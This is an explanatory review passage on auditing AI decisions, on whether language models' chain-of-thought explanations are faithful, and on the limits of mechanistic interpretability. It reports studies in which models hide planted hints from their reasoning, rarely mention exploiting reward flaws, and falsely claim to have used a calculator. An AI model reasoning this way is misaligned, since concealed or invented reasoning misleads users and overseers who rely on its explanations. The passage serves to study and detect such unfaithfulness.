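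A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but LIME may still have been a bad choice. The bank may have picked a neighbourhood so wide that the explanation misses what matters to this applicant. The models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME would also pass, because LIME gives a misleading result for them even when run correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained its model. This would help only if someone also checked the training program and data for manipulation. A correct explanation can also reveal almost nothing, as Günther and colleagues showed for gradients when the model could be any differentiable function.

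### Testing the decisions directly

An auditor who mainly wants to know whether a model is faulty or unfair can ignore the provider's explanations and test the model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well this works with an AI auditor. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made 24 flawed copies. Each copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or contained a sudden jump in risk with no medical reason. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could run each model on any patient it made up but could not see inside the model. It audited every model three times.

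GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically within about 16 minutes. The three misses were all on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own surrogates, which reproduced nearly 98 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs. Few doctors would find these surrogates easy to read, because they had a median of 128 terms.

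False alarms were a bigger problem. Of the 1,089 reported faults that Liu and Yang could check, 60 per cent failed the test they had set beforehand. Most of these were real but small jumps, but 15 per cent of the 1,089 described something they could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. The auditor does not have to trust the list, because a program can check each report by running the model again.

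Three conditions made the task easier than a real audit. The planted flaws were large, and a typical one would lower a patient's predicted risk from 50 to 27 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the three kinds of problem. Every question also received an honest answer, which a company under investigation might not give. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what those searches found.

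A provider that recognises the auditor's questions can hide unfairness by changing very few answers. If an audit tolerates a gap of ε between two groups' approval rates and the real gap is d, the provider must change at least

(d − ε) × size of the smaller group

answers. With 200 people in each group, hiding one percentage point above the limit takes two changed answers out of 400. An auditor can include some people whose real decisions they already know, perhaps because they applied as ordinary customers. With 20 such people, the chance of catching one of the two changes is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10 per cent. If the provider had to hide ten percentage points, it would need to change 20 answers, and the chance would rise to 64 per cent.

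Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit questions among many others. The provider must answer all of them, and the auditor uses an encrypted lookup to read only the answers they want, so the provider never learns which answers were read. They prove that the provider then has to change many more answers to pass, and so is more likely to contradict a decision the auditor already knows.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) compares the provider's answers with a second source of data. In one test, this comparison detected 80 per cent of cases in which the provider had changed answers at random and 57 per cent of those in which it had shifted scores. Requiring proof that each answer came from the model the provider had committed to would prevent it from changing answers, but would take much more computing.

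### Fixing the procedure in advance

Most of the cherry-picking that Hinns and colleagues describe depends on the provider choosing a rule, a seed or a method after seeing the results. They therefore recommend that providers declare their settings, seeds and computing budget, and that regulators agree on standard procedures for each industry. If the bank in their example had declared the "fewest changes" rule beforehand, it would have had to report e1 and reveal that gender mattered.

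Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models in *Adversarial Multiplicity*. A company can train many models that are almost equally accurate and keep the one that gives the decision it wants. An auditor with the code and data can retrain that model and get the same result, so nothing looks wrong. The auditor can detect the selection only if the company registered in advance its plan for choosing a model. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields such as credit scoring, hiring and criminal justice, and found that none of these fields requires such a plan.

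Chou and colleagues recommend registration for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. Companies that frequently update their models cannot plan every change, so the researchers want them to keep dated copies. An applicant could then challenge a decision using the model that made it. Explanations need the same safeguard, because an auditor who tests a newer model may get a different explanation even if the original was honest.

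Even a rule fixed in advance may not reveal discrimination. If the bank had declared "shortest distance" beforehand, it could have reported e3 without cherry-picking, and the woman would still not have learned that gender mattered. A regulator concerned about gender discrimination therefore also needs to require a direct test, in which the bank changes only the gender on each file and reports how many decisions change.

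## Do language models' own explanations match how they reached the answer?

A bank that uses a language model to judge loan applications can ask the model for its reasons. Language models write text one word or part of a word at a time, computing each from all the text so far, so the network that makes a decision can also write an explanation in ordinary English. Researchers often treat such text as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at papers that use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before it answers. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers also treated those steps as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

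### Before or after the answer

Suppose the bank's language model writes "refuse" and then, when someone asks why, adds a paragraph about the applicant's short employment. The paragraph cannot have affected the decision, which came first. It is a post-hoc explanation, but it comes from the model itself rather than from a separate procedure.

If the model writes its reasoning before its decision, the reasoning becomes part of the input from which it computes the decision. The reasoning is not post-hoc to the extent that the decision depends on it. But something else in the input, such as the applicant's name, may have made a refusal almost certain before the model wrote a word. The reasoning is then post-hoc in effect, even though it comes first. Plausible reasoning reads the same in both cases, so researchers have to test how much the decision depends on it.

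### Planted hints

The most common test gives the model a reason that the researchers already know about:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues such as a pattern in the answer positions or a suggestion from an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. Young also reports results from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

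Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The 498 questions covered academic subjects and graduate-level science, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. When the hint was in words, the models switched to the hinted answer in about a third of the runs, or 10,276 cases. In 69.7 per cent of these cases, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

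These figures depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a method that searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| The hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
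| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Young concludes that reasoning is least likely to acknowledge social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. With a second method, which uses a keyword search, the professor's opinion has the highest acknowledgment rate. The search counts any mention of what the professor believes, even if the reasoning does not rely on it. The models' ranking also depends on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 and first with the second method.

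DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so some models may have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint.

Reasoning models usually write their reasoning separately from the final answer. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one answer and not for reasons.

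### Incomplete or false?

Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant partly because of a manager's note, but its reasoning discusses only the applicant's debts. That reasoning is incomplete, but it may be right that the debts mattered. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases. They then applied other tests to those cases.

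One of these tests edits the model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues introduced several versions in 2023: they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. Zaman and Srivastava replaced all of it with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of the cases that had failed the hint test, and in one setting it did so in 60 per cent.

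In another test, researchers train the model to unlearn one step of its written reasoning, then ask the question again without letting it write any reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful, and one faithful step is enough for the whole reasoning text to pass. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could test passed. Passing this lenient test shows that the answer relies on knowledge expressed in at least one step, but the other steps could still be irrelevant.

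Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question, to see whether the model would mention the hint if it had more chances. With the professor hint, one model had about a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as evidence that single texts are merely incomplete. But if a model mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is already

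1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

and a user normally sees one attempt. For two less conspicuous hints, more attempts made little difference to the small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this contrast counts against random variation, but a low starting rate would produce it too. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, 16 attempts give only a 1.6 per cent chance.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question and a reasoning text. Then

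direct effect = p(question with hint, old reasoning) − p(plain question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(plain question, new reasoning) − p(plain question, old reasoning)

where the model wrote the old reasoning without the hint and the new reasoning with it. For the indirect effect, the model never sees the hint itself, only the text that it wrote under the hint's influence. With the professor hint, this text made the hinted answer more likely for all three small models on all three datasets, even though it did not mention the hint. The reasoning was therefore not just decoration.

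This shows that the reasoning can affect the answer, but it does not help a reader who needs to know about the hint. Suppose an applicant's name leads the bank's model to write a harsh paragraph about employment, which then leads to a refusal. The paragraph passes this test because it has a large indirect effect, but the applicant does not learn that the name mattered. American lenders are not allowed to omit a principal reason for refusing credit, so an incomplete explanation can be as serious for them as a false one.

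### Easy and hard tasks

Tests that edit the reasoning have the opposite weakness, because they can fail a correct explanation. A model that can add 2 and 3 without writing anything will still answer 5 after someone deletes its working, even if the working was accurate. The result therefore depends on how much the model needs the text. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended more on its reasoning than either smaller or larger models in the same family. This is probably because the small models could not make good use of the reasoning and the large ones often did not need it.

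Hint tests have a similar problem. The forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why written reasoning mentions anything at all. One reason is that the model needs intermediate results it cannot compute in a single pass through its network. It can use a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is A" without intermediate results, so training for correct answers gives it little reason to write the hint down.

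METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this idea with harder clues. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took mathematics questions that the model had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to small puzzles, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing any reasoning.

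METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could almost never solve in this way, and found only three in which the reasoning plausibly hid the use of the clue. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out, which is a looser standard than Young's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23. This counts as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false source for the numbers. When METR required a mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

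The result follows partly from the design, since a model that cannot solve a clue without writing has to write down the steps. It still matters that the steps were nearly always readable. METR needed an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues consistently, and acknowledges that the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

The steps a language model writes out for a long tax calculation are therefore likely to be more informative than the reasons it gives for a quick judgement about a person. Bias usually resembles the easy clues, because a model needs no intermediate steps to treat a name or a postcode as a bad sign. Its written reasoning can easily leave that influence out.

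### Predicting the model's behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that hint tests stop working once models no longer follow hints. Young's models still followed them often, but a test that needs no trick has other advantages too. This one asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case:

1. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
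2. The researchers take another real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first answer and guesses how the first model will answer the new case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both guesses with the first model's actual answer.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

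gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain on 7,000 pairs of cases was between 11 and 37 per cent. It averaged 43 per cent on diabetes data but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of people.

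Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve. Bias was not the usual cause of misleading explanations. On income data, changes in education raised the risk of a misleading explanation, but changes in sex or race did not.

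An explanation could also help the predictor because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Google's Gemma 3. They conclude that models have some privileged access to their own workings. The difference is consistent across five families of models but small. Another model's explanation provided about 90 per cent of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model that made the decision.

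A stricter version of the test makes the model predict its own behaviour. Researchers ask it to edit the input so that its answer would change, then give it the edited input. If the bank's model explains that a permanent job would have led to approval, they change the job and check whether the answer becomes approval. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related check in which the model blacks out the words it identifies as important, and researchers see whether the answer changes. Both are versions of the deletion and counterfactual tests used for other explanations, except that the model chooses the change.

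*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at finding edits that changed their own answers. Their success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, though this can't continue for long, since five doublings would take a model from 40 to 100 per cent. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear trend with size among the commercial models, and Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often its reasoning acknowledged hints. A model can therefore get better at finding edits that reverse its answer without becoming more likely to mention what influenced it.

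### How Claude adds 36 and 59

All these tests examine only what a model writes, so a false account of its method can pass them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92, and another part computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

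Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. Its explanation, that it uses the addition method taught in school, is false about the steps but very useful for predicting its answers, since that method also gives the right sum. The bank's programs P and Q raise the same problem because they return the same decisions by different steps. Asking the model for more sums would not reveal the error unless it got one wrong.

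Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in reasoning that came before the answer. They asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. In one case, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation inside the network. In another, the user suggested a final answer of 4. Since the cosine had to be multiplied by 5 to get the final answer, the network divided 4 by 5 and the model presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. By contrast, when the model had to find the square root of 0.64, it did compute the square root of 64, and a wrong suggestion did not change its final answer.

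These are selected examples from one model, and the method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that such mismatches occur, but not how often. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to automate the comparison by training a classifier on traces of the network's computation to find where written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

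### Training models to explain themselves

Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't directly reward complete reasoning. According to Young, Anthropic's researchers found that such training made reasoning modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. When they trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models used the hints more but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a more encouraging result. Across successive versions of Olmo 3, a model with public training stages, explanations seemed to become more faithful during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

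Developers can also reward the explanation itself. Zaman and Srivastava discuss a 2025 method by Turpin and colleagues that trains models to state when they are exploiting a flaw in their reward. The test cases closely resembled the training cases, so it is unclear how far this carries over to other influences. Zaman and Srivastava warn that rewarding models for mentioning planted hints could teach them to mention hints without making the rest of their reasoning more accurate.

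Another approach makes the answer depend on the explanation. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The program shows exactly how the answer follows, but not why the model chose that translation. The method also does not work for open-ended questions that cannot be expressed as a program.

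*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes using its prediction test as a reward. The reward would favour explanations that show how a model will treat similar cases, which is what a loan applicant needs. It would not correct Claude's account of addition, because an observer who believes that account already predicts the right sums.

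## Does looking inside the network give a faithful explanation?

Claude's account of its own arithmetic was wrong, and researchers discovered this only by examining the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network runs by studying its internal parts. Researchers can test claims about the network's steps, as well as its outputs, by changing an internal value while it runs and observing the effect.

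The bank's programs P and Q return the same decisions, but P checks income first and Q checks postcode first. Suppose each program stores the result of its first check and then combines it with the other feature. Both programs refuse an applicant with a high income and an unfavoured postcode, and both refuse an applicant with a low income and a favoured postcode. If we replace the first applicant's stored result with the second's, P has "low income" in storage and still refuses, but Q has "favoured postcode" in storage, reads the first applicant's high income and approves.

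Trained networks can differ in a similar way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 small networks all solved the same task perfectly, but the smallest group of units carrying the key variable had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network.

### Testing a circuit

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed a well-known one for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a book to someone, the model continues with "Mary". In their proposal, some parts of the network signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later parts use this signal to copy the other name.

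Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, tested where the network holds the signal:

1. Run the model on "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and record its activations, which are the numbers its units output.
2. Run it on the same sentence with "John and Mary" at the start, but overwrite the activations of the part under test with the recorded ones.
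3. Check whether the model now gives the wrong name, John.

Swapping the activation along a single direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, changed the answer in 74.8 per cent of cases. The direction lies in the main channel that carries information between layers.

Causal abstraction turns this test into a comparison between a network and a proposed algorithm. Researchers replace one of the algorithm's intermediate values with its value for another input, and do the same to the matching activations in the network. Then

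interchange accuracy = share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts

### Many explanations that fit

A perfect score does not guarantee that the network runs the proposed algorithm. Suppose a network runs program Q and keeps a copy of the income until its second step. A researcher who believes that the network runs P can mistake this copy for P's stored result. Swapping the copy always has the effect that P predicts, so P and Q both score 100 per cent.

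Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units and output yes when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. It contained 85 circuits that each gave every right answer on their own. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with their activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also took two of the 56 formulas that the network could in principle be using and tried to match them to its units. Both could be matched with perfect interchange accuracy, and there were 159 different ways to do so.

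Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had exactly one reading.

Some of these differences may be trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adding a variable with no effect on the output creates a new circuit that is just as faithful. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits still left more than one explanation.

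In language models, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons with their activations from the first step alone usually made three small models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, there were two subsets with no neuron in common that could each do so alone. (Yavuz judged this from the models' scores for the two answers and did not check the text they would write.)

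Yavuz's subsets need not contradict each other, because a network can perform the same function in several places. The interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found often conflict, since they attribute different algorithms to the same units. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several circuits that overlap little and all closely reproduce the model's behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the network that some very different ones must give almost the same result.

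The circuit found also depends on the choice of examples and settings. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes stability guarantees as a remedy. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

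Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it serves its purpose. An engineer who wants to change the network's output can use either of two subsets that work. A regulator asking whether a bank's program used an applicant's income has a harder problem, because P and Q give different answers to that question.

### Which mappings to allow

A network rarely stores an algorithm's variable in one unit, so researchers usually transform a layer's activations into new variables, swap one of them and transform back. Most researchers allow only rotations because they assume that networks store each variable along a direction. But the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible transformation, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that when all of these are allowed, any algorithm for a task matches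 any network that solves it.

The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can; that every layer gives different inputs different activations; that every output is still reachable from every layer; and that the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. A sufficiently complex transformation can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and set activations that make the network output that answer. Because the transformation itself carries out the algorithm, the match gives no information about the network.

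This also happened in practice, even with networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained a second neural network as the transformation for language models with random weights, and interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent on the task with two names. One model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex transformation fitted it almost perfectly from the start. When the transformation was a rotation, interchange accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

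The problem showed up in tests on sentences with names that were not in the transformation's training data, where interchange accuracy was low. Allowing only rotations also prevents the trivial matches, but growing evidence suggests that networks store some variables in ways no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a transformation may be.

### Swaps that create an effect

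A swap can also mislead when the transformation is simple. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The input affects the output only through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. If we run the network on x = 1 and overwrite the sum h₁ + h₂ with its value for x = 5, dividing the change equally between the two units, each rises by 2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The sum appears to carry the input, but only because the overwrite made h₂ nonzero, which no input does.

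To look for this effect in GPT-2 Small, they searched for a direction in a block of layer 8 that seemed to play no significant part in the task. They then removed the part of the direction that, like h₁, cannot affect later computation, and repeated the swap. They did the same for the direction in the main channel.

| What they swapped | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers changed |
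|---|---|---|
| Whole block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the main channel | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

Makelov and colleagues regard the direction in the block as an illusion because it lost most of its effect, and the one in the main channel as faithful because it kept nearly all of its effect.

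In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this check can also reject genuine directions. When they apply it to h₃, which does carry the signal, the output is 1.8, compared with 5 for the full swap. However, they did not rescale the shortened direction to unit length, which the swapping formula requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the misleading direction. Without it, the misleading direction gives a higher output than h₃, at 2.6. Either way, the check fails to tell the two directions apart in this tiny network, which supports the objection, though not for the reason given.

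Wu and colleagues also treat a direction that changes 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so a part can matter even if it does not change the answer on its own. They also note that the labels in their small network are artificial, because rotating its hidden units would let the misleading direction take the place of h₃. Calling a direction an illusion therefore assumes that some ways of dividing a network into parts are more real than others. That assumption is more plausible in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

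In some of the original experiments, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As a simpler precaution, Wu and colleagues recommend fitting directions on many examples and testing them on others.

That precaution is not always enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. If the model carries a 1, as people do, then swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not find a carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear transformation did, and the swaps worked well on new sums. Yet deleting the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The transformation had linked two directions, one that separates sums with a carry from those without and another that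 changes the answer by 10. The model probably does not use this link, although networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

The same technique found a variable in another model that made the verb plural when the subject was a woman, as in "the woman are". No competent model of English needs such a variable. For real subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs could line up with the direction that changed the output, so checking whether they line up can help expose a false match.

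### Random networks as a control

Researchers also need internal parts that they can interpret, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by rewriting a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with most of the z's equal to 0

Each direction d is a candidate feature. A language model reads texts that activate the feature and describes what they have in common. The feature gets a high score if this description predicts where else the feature is active.

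Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this method with the kind of randomisation check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heat maps. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the automated interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random networks. One likely reason is that text already has a simple structure, in which each word is rare, and a random network preserves it.

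Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words or word fragments, whereas those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A readable feature of a random network may even be faithful to the little that the network computes. The score therefore does not show that training produced the feature, and Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones.

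*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, four types of autoencoder reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. On real language models, autoencoders with parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them, scored 0.87 for readability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. In a test of editing the model's knowledge, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

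A random control has to test the specific claim being made. Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals made no difference. Their activations were nearly constant, so the model depended on them even though they carried no detectable information about the particular city.

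Researchers can compare a proposed circuit with random circuits of the same size. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did this for a network that classifies sprays of particles. A circuit of six attention heads (parts that move information between positions in the input) scored 0.953 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and 8 of the 200 sets did at least as well as the circuit, so it is unusually good but not unique.

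### How much the explanation leaves out

An explanation can pass these tests and still cover only part of the computation. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method for following a language model's steps. The method replaces some of the model's layers with more readable approximations, then draws an attribution graph showing how strongly each internal feature influenced others on a given prompt.

On that prompt, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the method guarantees this match by adding back whatever the approximations miss as unexplained "error" terms. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. In related circuits built from sparse autoencoders, removing some of the error terms severely disrupts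 the model.

A fairer test runs the replacement without such help. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes between approximating a layer's activations and reproducing the whole model's output. Transcoders, the kind of approximation used in attribution graphs, fell between two neuron-based alternatives at approximating activations but did substantially worse than every neuron-based version at reproducing the model's output.

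An attribution graph also does not specify how features combine. In the bank's model, it could show that income and postcode both influenced a decision without showing that the model multiplies them. The graph alone is therefore not enough to calculate the model's output, which is why *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes its own explanations as incomplete.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, says there is no agreed way to measure how complete an explanation is. It suggests measuring the share of a model's behaviour that a circuit accounts for, like the share of variance that a regression explains. This measure would reveal large omissions, but it could not distinguish between the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one network, because they would all score 100 per cent.
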